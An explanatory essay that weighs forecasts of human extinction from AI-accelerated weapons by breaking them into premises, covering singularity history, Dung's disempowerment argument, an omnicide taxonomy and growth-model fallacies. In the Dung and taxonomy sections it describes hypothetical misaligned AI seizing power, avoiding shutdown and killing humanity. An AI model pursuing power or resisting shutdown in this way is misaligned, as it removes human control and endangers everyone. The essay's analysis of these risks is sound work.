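# Could military technology cause human extinction by 2100? How to judge the forecasts

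## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

People have forecast that weapons will end the human species since the first years of the nuclear age. In a newer version of the forecast, artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up research of every kind, including weapons research, until states or even small groups hold arms that can kill everyone. Writers on the subject often call this expected acceleration a "singularity", a word with several meanings. They also use "extinction", "existential" and "catastrophic" for outcomes that differ by billions of lives.

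In its strongest form, the claim is a chain of cause and effect. AI systems do more and more scientific work, so science moves faster. Faster science produces deadlier weapons before governments have built defences or agreed on limits. Rival states cannot safely hold back while others arm, so they deploy the weapons, and sooner or later a war or an accident sets them off, killing everyone before 2100.

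Singularity Weblog's *Dawn of the Kill-Bots*, an essay on the arming of machines in Iraq and Afghanistan, makes a similar claim. Its author expects advanced weapons to spread at an accelerating rate throughout the century. He thinks conflict among people, or between people and machines, will become more likely as the singularity approaches, and he allows that well-armed machines may one day be able to destroy the human race. He grants that a global war with non-conventional weapons may look unlikely at present, and he distinguishes the capability to destroy humanity from the intent to do so.

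History gives some support to the idea that faster science would lead to deadlier weapons. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists assault rifles, stealth technology, biological and chemical weapons and the atomic bomb among past advances, alongside penicillin, the transistor radio and synthetic fertiliser. If that pattern holds, a general speed-up in research would bring new weapons as well as new medicines, but the pattern is not evidence that any of those weapons could kill everyone.

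### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Human extinction means the death of every human being. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gives an example from nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. In his example, someone maliciously releases bacterium-sized machines that copy themselves, feed on organic matter and eat up the biosphere.

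A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors. Many surveys set the threshold at the death of at least 10% of all people within a few years. A nuclear war that killed one billion of the world's roughly eight billion people would meet that threshold and leave about seven billion alive.

An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Most people could survive one, for example if an AI system permanently took control of the world. Bostrom's definition covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He calls sudden extinction a "bang", and a future in which human life continues but can never develop further a "crunch". His remaining categories, "shrieks" and "whimpers", cover successor societies that realise only a small part of what was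 possible or gradually lose what people value. A world war with conventional weapons or a small nuclear exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, falls outside all of these because humanity could eventually recover.

Bostrom's use of "risk" can include outcomes that later prove impossible. He counts all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia as an existential risk partly because nobody can be sure that humanity would survive it. He also counts the first atomic test because some people worried at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which is now known to be physically impossible. When a writer in this tradition calls a weapon an existential risk, the label may reflect uncertainty about the result, so the reader still has to ask whether the weapon could physically kill everyone.

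Headlines and summaries often confuse one of these outcomes with another. According to the subtitle of Bill Joy's *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), new technologies threaten to make humans "an endangered species", which would still have living members. But a University of Washington course page describes the essay's main theme as the danger, "and maybe the overwhelming likelihood", of wiping out human beings. Forecasts can be misreported in the same way. A forecaster's figure for existential catastrophe includes futures in which billions of people are alive, and an editor who presents it as the odds that AI will "wipe out humanity" treats those futures as extinction.

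The evidence on weapons, war and forecasting has a vocabulary of its own.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | A weapon that selects and attacks targets without a human decision for each attack | A drone that searches an area and picks its own target |
| Nuclear winter | Cooling and crop failure that follow when burning cities send soot into the upper atmosphere | Harvests fail in countries that no bomb hit |
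| Nuclear command and control | The people, sensors, communications and rules through which a government orders the use of nuclear weapons or holds them back | An early-warning satellite and the officer who reads its signal |
| Offence–defence balance | How much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defence | A cheap drone that only a costly missile can stop favours the attacker |
| Power law | A distribution in which very large events are rare but much commoner than under a bell curve | Earthquakes: a great many small ones, a few enormous ones |
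| Conditional probability | The probability of one event given that another has happened | The chance that nobody survives, given that a nuclear war has begun |
| Superforecaster | A person with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments | A volunteer who outscores most other entrants year after year |

### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value tends to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that in the technological use, the function is the rate of progress. A technological singularity is thus a hypothetical point at which technology changes too fast for people to foresee or steer, though writers differ on the details.

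The oldest known use of "singularity" in this sense is attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann and survives in a single sentence by his friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their known form. Ulam does not mention thinking machines or weapons in the sentence. It is also weak evidence for von Neumann's exact views, because the wording is Ulam's and the conversation is undated. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his draft of the obituary as hasty and still uncorrected, though he expected to have time for changes.

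The British mathematician I. J. Good, in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people could, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The term now refers to a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did.

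Extinction forecasts often borrow Good's argument, but his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention that people *need* to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Gizmodo's headline for an account of the paper left out "need" and described a superintelligent machine as perhaps the last thing humanity invents, which makes a remark about convenience read as a threat.

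The version most people now have in mind comes from Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted that technology would make greater-than-human intelligence possible within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. He listed several routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, so the period he gave has not yet ended. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress.

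Vinge calls physical extinction "one possibility", and perhaps not the most frightening, although someone who read only his abstract could take "the human era will be ended" as a forecast of extinction. He also considers that the singularity may never come, in which case hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s and machines would remain powerful tools. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose dates *Machines of Loving Grace* reports, expects AI that can do everything a human can by 2029, and by 2045 a singularity in which people merge with their machines and multiply their intelligence a billionfold.

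None of these accounts includes everyone's death in its definition. The extinction forecast takes its mechanism from Good and the idea of a sharp break from Vinge, then adds weapons and war. But Vinge described the singularity as a point where existing models must be discarded. If the models fail there, they are as unreliable for predicting extinction as for predicting plenty.

### "Second singularity"

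The phrase "second singularity" has no settled meaning. A writer who calls AI the second singularity must have some earlier upheaval in mind as the first, and people disagree about which upheavals count.

*Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article by the economist Robin Hanson, gives the most careful count of past singularities. Hanson defines a singularity as an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, followed by very rapid and uneven change, and he looks for such departures in the growth of the human economy. He finds them at the start of farming and the start of industry, when growth became 60 to 250 times as fast. He treats two earlier candidates as far more speculative: the start of the growth of animal brains and the start of the universe's growth after the big bang. By this count, the next singularity would be "at least the third one, and perhaps the fifth".

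Other lists differ. Fabius Maximus' *The next singularity will change everything* (2019) includes fire and writing, which Hanson leaves out because they did not change the basic rate of growth. Foresight Institute's *Singularity part 2* lists only farming and industry, but describes the next change as the second half of the information technology revolution and predicts a milder jump. The writer Calum Chace places two singularities in this century, both tied to AI. Ben Zweibelson's *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023), an article in a US Marine Corps journal, comes closest to the phrase. It says a singularity would create a "second revolution" after the cognitive revolution, in which early humans gained the capacity for complex shared ideas, including war.

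| Who counts | Earlier upheavals | Place of the AI singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum | Farming and industry; possibly the growth of brains and of the universe | At least third, perhaps fifth |
| Fabius Maximus | Fire, farming, writing, industry | Fifth, if nothing else counts |
| Foresight Institute | Farming, industry | Third |
| Chace | An "economic singularity" of technological unemployment | Second of a pair |
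| Zweibelson | The cognitive revolution, some 30,000 to 70,000 years ago | "Second revolution" |

Nuclear weapons could also count as the first singularity. They are a natural choice in an argument about war, although none of these writers uses them that way. The choice of precedent affects how the forecast sounds, because farming and industry were bursts of growth that left humanity far more numerous, whereas many informed people expected the atomic bomb to kill everyone.

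Hanson did not expect extinction. He thought wars between robots and humans were possible, but argued that robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate people. His forecast of another singularity is firmer in the published article than in his last draft. The article opens with an economy that he expects to follow a dramatic break with the past, whereas in the draft he had written only that it "may follow" one. He complained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the published wording was too bold.

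### How worry about weapons joined worry about AI

Von Neumann had both worries. He did early work on the theory of computing machines, sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission and chaired the committee on intercontinental missiles. According to Ulam, he believed after the Second World War that another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate. Ulam added that this fear had "proved fortunately wrong". He suspected that von Neumann had relied too much on formal game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, and so had seen events as more rational than they are. Bostrom repeats a report that von Neumann called it absolutely certain that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. No such war has happened, which suggests he was too certain, but the danger may still have been real.

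Vinge brought military rivalry into the argument about AI in 1993. He wrote that work towards superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that each advance in automation gives such an economic, military and even artistic advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first. He was reasoning about incentives and did not examine any past attempt to restrain a weapon.

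Joy's essay of 2000 reached a much wider public. Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, dated his unease to meeting Kurzweil at a conference in autumn 1998. His subject was genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. The Register (2000) reported that he thought them more dangerous than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction, chiefly because their products might copy themselves and because they do not require massive resources. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large plants, but Joy argued that knowledge alone would be enough with the newer technologies, so individuals or small groups could cause destruction on a scale once possible only for states. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

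Readers immediately compared Joy's essay with Einstein's 1939 letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb, according to PrincetonInfo's *Manifest Technology*. Joy also looked to the nuclear era for a remedy, citing the Pugwash Conferences, where participants have discussed arms control since 1957. He thought they had begun about 15 years too late.

Two years later Bostrom, who cites the controversy over Joy's article, listed weapons and AI together among the ways humanity might end. He ranked the sudden disasters roughly by likelihood, as a basis for discussion, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, and badly programmed superintelligence and engineered pathogens lower down. His argument about nanotechnology already has most of the structure of the later claim about AI and weapons. He thought a destructive self-copying machine would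 be considerably easier to build than a defence against it. Even with defences in place, he feared an arms race in which each state would have strong reasons to keep adding weapons and, in a crisis, to strike first. In his superintelligence scenario, people die because the system's makers gave it the wrong goal, not because anyone used it as a weapon. For example, when told to solve a mathematical problem, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculator.

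Zweibelson's two 2023 articles combine these strands from within a military institution. He starts with the usual description of how people and machines share decisions in war. With a human "in the loop", the machine advises and a person approves each action. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts while a person supervises. A defence system might fire at incoming rockets immediately but wait for an operator when it detects something as large as an aircraft. He argues that hypersonic missiles and large swarms leave too little time for such supervision, so people will fall "behind the loop" and end up "under" it, where they can neither follow nor reverse the decisions they are subject to and, for the first time, humans no longer direct war.

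The companion article, *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023), takes up Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a single authority that makes the highest-level decisions for all of civilisation. An AI singleton could end war, but it could also trigger a catastrophic war between those who have one and those still racing to build their own. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the same Marine Corps press, urges military advisers to treat such existential dangers as different in kind from nuclear or chemical weapons.

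Zweibelson writes that superior machines may elevate, transform, enslave or eliminate humanity, and he considers it just as likely that a war fought with lesser AI would send society back to "a new Stone Age". Of these outcomes, only elimination is extinction. A new Stone Age would be a global catastrophe, and an existential one if the survivors could never recover. Zweibelson does not predict extinction by a given date. He calls *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* a thought piece, and in 2023 he wrote that AI able to match people at every task was decades away, "if ever possible".

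## Breaking the forecast into premises

Nobody can test a forecast of extinction by waiting for the outcome, because a correct forecast would leave no one to confirm it. But if the forecast rests on an argument made up of separate steps, people can check many of those steps in advance. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which restates opinions about AI risk as numbered premises, attributes to the investor Marc Andreessen the view that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. This objection is strong against a bare warning that AI and weapons will end humanity, but weaker against an argument with steps that people can check.

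### The five premises

The forecast described in the previous section needs five claims to hold, all of them before 2100:

- A: AI makes technology accelerate sharply.
- B: The result is a weapon or arsenal able to kill everyone.
- C: Somebody builds it and fields it.
- D: Somebody, or some machine, uses it at full scale.
- E: Defences fail and no group of people survives.

Each premise takes the earlier ones as given. The question at D is how likely full-scale use would be in a world that has already invented and deployed the weapon, and such a world may be far more dangerous than the present one. The probability of the whole chain is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

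P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C) × P(E given A, B, C and D)

Premise A is about the pace of technology as a whole, so better scores on AI tests are not enough to establish it. The premise would look doubtful if AI systems did most of the work in research laboratories for a decade and new medicines, materials and machines still arrived at the old rate.

Faster science does not produce a weapon by itself. In the Hungarian paper *A technológiai szingularitás és a tömegpusztító fegyverek egyes hasonlóságai és különbségei*, Ollári (2025) compares the singularity with weapons of mass destruction. He concludes that AI alone does not meet the definition of such a weapon, which requires enormous destruction within a relatively short time. He thinks the danger comes from networked devices that would let an AI make or control weapons that do meet it. Premise B therefore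 needs to name a weapon, and "able to kill everyone" has to mean that its full use would kill everyone if nobody defended against it. Physical modelling could provide evidence against B by showing that some inhabited regions would stay liveable after such use, but it could not rule out weapons that nobody has thought of.

Premise C can be false even if the weapon is feasible, since a government may see little use in one that would also kill its own citizens. The premise would lose support if several states were able to build such a weapon but did not do so for decades, and inspectors could confirm this.

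The words "at full scale" in premise D exclude a war that stops after a few weapons are used. It would be evidence against D if rivals went through many serious crises, or even a limited use of the weapon, without escalating to full-scale use. A single narrow escape would be weak evidence for or against D.

Premise E separates extinction from a global catastrophe. A weapon that killed 99% of eight billion people would leave 80 million alive. Trials would weaken E if they showed that vaccines or protective suits stop the agent, or that isolated communities can feed themselves for years without outside supplies.

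### Dung's argument for disempowerment by 2100

*The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), is one of the few published arguments that state every step and also give a date. Dung concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, meaning that people will never again be able to determine their own future. Either humans go extinct, or they survive but AI systems decide their living conditions, much as humans now decide those of chimpanzees.

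The argument has four substantive premises:

1. By 2100, humanity will be capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If humanity can build such AI, someone will.
3. If someone does, at least some of this AI will be misaligned, which means that it will not try to do what its designers want.
4. If misaligned AI with this power exists, some of it will try to disempower humanity.

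Dung bases the first premise mainly on the record of AI models gaining abilities as developers train them with more data and computing power. He cites a projection that the computing power available for training the largest models will grow by roughly ten orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2100. His argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, because machines could reach the required level gradually.

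In support of the second premise, Dung argues that companies want the profits from automation and states want the military advantage. He adds that as ideas spread and hardware gets cheaper, more and more groups will be able to build powerful AI, and it takes only one reckless group to do so. He considers the restraint of nuclear weapons a poor guide to whether AI will be restrained. Only well-resourced actors, typically states, can build nuclear weapons, other states can watch the large projects involved, and the weapons add little to economic growth.

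He argues that misalignment is likely because designers cannot list everything people care about, or be sure that a system will keep its intended goals in situations unlike those in training. With AI this powerful, every developer would have to align it correctly on the first attempt. The fourth premise follows because power is useful for almost any goal. For example, an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could make more of them if it controlled the world's resources and nobody could switch it off.

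The fifth and final premise is that if such an AI tries to disempower humanity by 2100, it will succeed by then. Dung admits that this is close to a tautology, because he defines a "capable" AI as one that would succeed if it tried. The question of whether people could resist is therefore part of the first premise, where it is easy to overlook. Someone may accept that AI will become extremely intelligent and still doubt that it would overcome every defence. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024) argues that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong forms of AI power, and that the case for expecting such power is speculative.

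Other critics dispute the fourth premise. Economists usually model war as leaving both sides worse off than a settlement would, even when the sides share no values, so an AI with alien goals might prefer to bargain. Supporters of Dung's conclusion can reply that bargaining fails when the sides disagree about who would win. If an AI puts its chance of victory at 99% and its human opponents put theirs at 50%, each will demand more than the other is willing to give.

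Dung's conclusion is also weaker than the forecast of extinction. He thinks extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment, because an AI would have little reason to keep people alive and could use the space and resources they need, but this additional step needs its own evidence. He also concedes that an all-out nuclear war might halt technological progress and prevent anyone from building the AI, so his argument could fail if a war killed billions but left survivors.

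### MacAskill and Moorhouse on destructive power and its use

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, deals with weapons more directly. It starts from premise A. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast. Once the AI total is comparable to the human total, they argue, overall research effort will grow at roughly the AI rate.

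In their simple model, a thousandfold increase in research effort would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They raise the requirement to ten thousandfold because some research depends on slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative projection, AI research capacity grows ten-billion-fold in the ten years after AI matches human researchers, so they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Their estimate assumes that AI can replace human researchers and that nobody organises a collective slowdown.

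They then distinguish two ways such progress could raise the risk of catastrophe, by increasing humanity's destructive power or by increasing the chance that someone uses that power.

On destructive power, they list engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, much larger nuclear arsenals and atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place. They also expect robots to build factories and more robots, which would let states produce far more weapons. These points fall under premises B and C.

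Their examples of how weapons could become more likely to be used belong to premise D. A nuclear-armed state with an effective missile defence could strike first without fear of retaliation, and a rival might attack before the defence was ready. A leading power might also start a war to stop a challenger from overtaking it. In both cases the danger grows even if nobody invents a deadlier bomb, so a forecaster who looks only at the size of arsenals would miss it.

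Faster technology could also leave leaders less time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. The thought experiment illustrates their worry that human judgement may not keep up with faster machines.

The paper offers much less on premise E. It warns that a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill *most* people if nobody had made very substantial preparations, and it recommends stockpiling protective equipment, tracking new diseases and using germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors. Its authors expect the yearly risk of global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years. They count extinction as only one kind of global catastrophe, so this is not a forecast that everyone will die.

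| Premise | Dung | MacAskill and Moorhouse |
|---|---|---|
| A: sharp acceleration | Sufficiently powerful AI by 2100, at a gradual or a rapid pace | A century of progress in a decade |
| B: a weapon able to kill everyone | No particular weapon; included in the word "capable" | Pathogens, drones, larger nuclear arsenals, atomically precise manufacturing |
| C: built and fielded | Profit, military rivalry and a growing number of developers | Rapid industrial growth makes mass production possible |
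| D: full-scale use | Misaligned AI tries to take power | Pressure to strike first; fear of being overtaken |
| E: no survivors | Included in "capable", plus a step from disempowerment to extinction | Most people could die if defences are not ready |

### Four routes to the same end

Military technology might kill everyone by four routes. Governments might use it in war, as in many of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples. An AI might act on its own behalf, as Dung describes. A small group might misuse the technology, or military systems might act outside their orders.

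*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies such events with a decision tree. It defines omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, which is looser than extinction. The first question is whether the killing was intended. If it wasn't, the omnicide is unintentional. If it was, the next question is who intended it: a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or an AI system. A case that fits several categories goes into the first one it fits.

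Omnicide counts as intentional if someone meant to kill some people, even if nobody meant to kill everyone. This rule comes from the law of homicide, where bystanders killed in an intended murder also count as murdered. A nuclear war begun to defeat one enemy would therefore be intentional omnicide by states if it killed nearly everybody.

| Route | Branch of the tree | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
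| War between states | States | B to E; also A, unless existing weapons could already kill everyone |
| Misuse by a small group | Individuals, or institutions if the group is a company | A to E, with a weapon cheap and simple enough for the group to make, steal or take over |
| Military systems acting outside their orders | Unintentional, states or AI, depending on who meant to kill | B to E, though D needs no human decision to start a war; A as for states |
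| AI as a party to the conflict | AI | A, at least for the abilities of AI itself; then B to E, using weapons that people have fielded or that the AI makes |

Military systems that exceed their orders are the hardest to classify. In the authors' example of omnicide by states, governments program "red lines" into fleets of armed drones. One side crosses a line, the drones retaliate, and this sets off further retaliation faster than leaders can stop it. The authors blame the states because their policies contained the original intention to kill. If a faulty sensor set off the same fleet when nobody had attacked, a reader could argue that the case belongs in the unintentional branch. A system that had formed its own aim of killing people would belong under AI.

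The distinction also helps with another of Andreessen's objections. He sees a contradiction in imagining AI that is powerful enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a software bug could derail it. Even if this objection works against Dung's argument, it does not apply to extinction through malfunctioning military systems, because their destructive power comes from the weapons and the software may be quite simple.

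Different routes to catastrophe call for different remedies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that the real problem is human frailty. It agrees that correcting familiar human limitations would reduce many serious risks, but doubts that every route depends on human frailty. Better communication between rival leaders, for example, could prevent a war between states and still do little to stop an AI that was trying to start one.

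The tree also covers a case outside the military forecast. In its scenario of unintentional omnicide, robots come to dominate the economy, solar panels and other machinery replace farmland, and most people starve. This requires no new weapon, so premises B to D do not describe it. An estimate of the total risk from AI may include such futures, so it should not be used as an estimate of the risk from weapons.

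Critch and Tsimerman give one story for each branch, and the stories differ in how many people die, which matters for premise E. The war between states kills "almost all" humans. In the institution story, a robotics company vaccinates its own staff and then releases a pathogen that kills "most" people. In the story about individuals, terrorists kill "most or all". Only the AI story includes an explanation of how the last survivors die. The machines no longer need people and begin to harvest the whole biosphere, humans included, for materials and fuel. Even in stories written to explain how omnicide could happen, the final step from a few survivors to none usually gets little attention.

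### Two opposite errors

A detailed story often seems more likely than a plain statement, although adding details cannot make it more likely. In July 1982, psychologists tested this on 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension at 0.47% on average. The combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens whenever both events do. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

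Readers can easily make the same mistake with stories of omnicide. In Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional scenario, humanoid robots become common from 2027 and fleets of unionised robots join the workforce in 2030. Such details make the story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. Critch and Tsimerman wrote the scenarios to answer the question "But how?", and a scenario can do that by showing that an outcome is possible, without showing how probable it is.

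People judge combined conditions more accurately when they count cases. In a related experiment, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack at any age. Only 25% of another group made this error when asked how many men out of 100 fit each description. Someone judging the forecast can likewise imagine 100 futures and ask in how many premise A is true, in how many of those B is also true, and so on.

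The opposite error makes an event look nearly impossible by cutting it into stages. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, uses the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to slightly under 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

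In the original post, *The multiple stage fallacy*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says the main cause is that people multiply absolute probabilities when they need conditional ones. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the fifth should rise. The multiplication rule is still correct when the probabilities are conditional and every stage is necessary, so Yudkowsky goes too far in advising against the whole style of reasoning. Premise A would fail the second condition if existing arsenals could already kill everyone, because a war between states could then cause extinction without any acceleration from AI.

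Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses a chain of premises but warns that the number of premises can affect the answer. People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the final estimate. Using very few premises can make the estimate too high by hiding how many things have to happen. Carlsmith also treats his result as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could occur without satisfying all his premises.

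*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes fault trees, which engineers in the nuclear industry use to trace the causes of system failures. In a fault tree of this forecast, the premises within each route meet at an AND gate, which requires all of them, so their conditional probabilities multiply. The four routes meet at an OR gate, which requires only one. If each route had an invented probability of 5% and all were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 18.5%, almost four times the probability for a single route.

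Combining routes can also exaggerate the danger. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that a forecaster who slightly overestimates each of many possible causes and then adds them up will get a very large total. The four routes also share premises, so they are not independent. If no fielded weapon can kill everyone, then none of wars between states, attacks by small groups or malfunctioning military systems could cause extinction, however many ways they could begin. A hostile AI still could, but only by hunting down the survivors or making the planet uninhabitable by other means.

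## Testing the premise that AI will make technology accelerate sharply

The forecast of extinction depends on Premise A, which requires the rate of technological improvement to keep rising, or at least to jump to the pace MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a century of progress in a decade. Steady improvement would not be enough. Technology improved quickly throughout the twentieth century, and governments still had years to respond to most new weapons.

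The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the singularity idea, said in an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast Into AI Safety that writers on the singularity typically have something even stronger in mind, namely hyperbolic growth. In hyperbolic growth, a quantity such as machine intelligence would reach infinity at a finite date.

### A growth model with three outcomes

Let x be the level of technology, and suppose that it changes over time according to

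dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)

The left side is the speed at which x rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and e measures feedback, the extent to which better technology helps improve technology further. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, k·x^e. As technology improves, this rate rises if e is above zero, stays at k if e is zero, and falls if e is below zero.

For any e other than zero, integrating the equation from a starting level x0 gives

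x(t) = (x0^(−e) − e·k·t)^(−1/e)

When e is positive, the expression in brackets shrinks as time passes and reaches zero at

t* = 1/(e·k·x0^e)

As t approaches t*, x goes to infinity. When e is zero, the solution is the exponential curve x0·exp(k·t), which becomes very large but is finite on every date. When e is negative, x keeps rising without reaching infinity, and its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

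The table uses x0 = 1 and k = 0.7 a year, so technology with no feedback doubles about once a year.

| e | Type of growth | x after 3 years | x after 10 years | Years until x is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | Slowing | 7.4 | About 400 | Never |
| 0 | Exponential | 8.2 | About 1,100 | Never |
| 0.05 | Hyperbolic | 9.2 | About 5,500 | 29 |
| 0.2 | Hyperbolic | 15.2 | Infinity already passed | 7 |

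After three years, the curves for e = −0.05, 0 and 0.05 are still so close together that a forecaster with slightly unreliable data could not tell them apart, although the 0.05 curve reaches infinity within thirty years and the others never do. Even a forecaster who is sure that e is positive needs to know it very precisely to predict when the curve reaches infinity. If the best estimate is 0.05, give or take 0.03, that could happen in anywhere from 18 to 71 years. Counting from 2026, any positive e below about 0.019 puts the date after 2100.

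No real technology can reach infinity, because energy, materials or people would run out first. The date t* is therefore the latest time by which e must have fallen to zero or below, and the model cannot predict what the world would look like by then. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) also points out that many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity.

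### A forecast of infinity that came due in 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot applied an equation of this kind to the human population in *Science*. They reasoned that because people communicate and cooperate, a larger population could protect itself better against hazards and grow faster, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, which compete for food until their numbers level off. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms writes their assumption in nearly the notation used above, with a best-fit feedback exponent of about 1, five times the strongest feedback in the table.

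They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, and they gave a margin of about five and a half years either way. The curve missed the historical estimates by about 7% on average. They also calculated that Napoleon, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 30 years, and they put their own accuracy at about ten.

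For mid-1960, the formula gives 2.8 billion people, close to the real figure of about 3.0 billion. For mid-2020, it gives 28.6 billion, when the world had about 7.8 billion. The date has now passed. *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, a Slovenian news report, puts the current population at roughly 8.3 billion.

The forecast fitted two thousand years of old data and then about three decades of new data. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the equation did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and population began to fall behind it only around 1993.

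The fit broke because the curve required population growth to rise from about 1.5% a year in 1960 to 15.5% a year in 2020. The real rate peaked in the early 1960s and then declined, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. People had become more numerous and better at solving problems, as the theory assumed, but they used their growing control over their lives to have fewer children. In the growth model, e had turned negative while the total was still rising.

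UA.News describes the curve as exponential. This common mistake matters here because an exponential curve never reaches infinity, so it gives no doomsday date. Von Foerster did not take the infinity literally. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he was using the equation as an attention-getting illustration, and his article recommended cutting family size to just over two children.

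The date was much less certain than the stated margin of error implied. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an adjustable version of the curve, suggests trying a doomsday around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99. The resulting curve still fits the two thousand years of historical data reasonably well, about as well as the original, but reaches infinity more than seventy years later. The published margin covered errors in fitting the chosen curve but not the possibility that the curve was wrong.

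### Modis's S-curve

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis has fitted a logistic curve, or S-curve, to the history of technology. This kind of curve looks exponential at first, is steepest at its midpoint and then levels off at a ceiling. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis applies it to 28 milestones, from the big bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He had compiled them from thirteen sources about twenty years earlier.

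Modis assumes that all the milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone. A short gap therefore means a large addition of complexity. For example, he dates the milestone for the transistor, nuclear energy and the structure of DNA to about 1950, and the next one, for the Internet, to about 1995. The 45-year gap gives the earlier milestone a complexity score of 1/45 in arbitrary units. He then fits curves to the scores and converts the predicted scores back into dates.

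Modis's logistic curve puts the next milestones in 2033, 2078 and 2146, with the gaps getting longer. An exponential curve through the same data predicts five milestones between 2009 and 2021. He says none of the five arrived and concludes that change is now at its fastest and will soon slow down.

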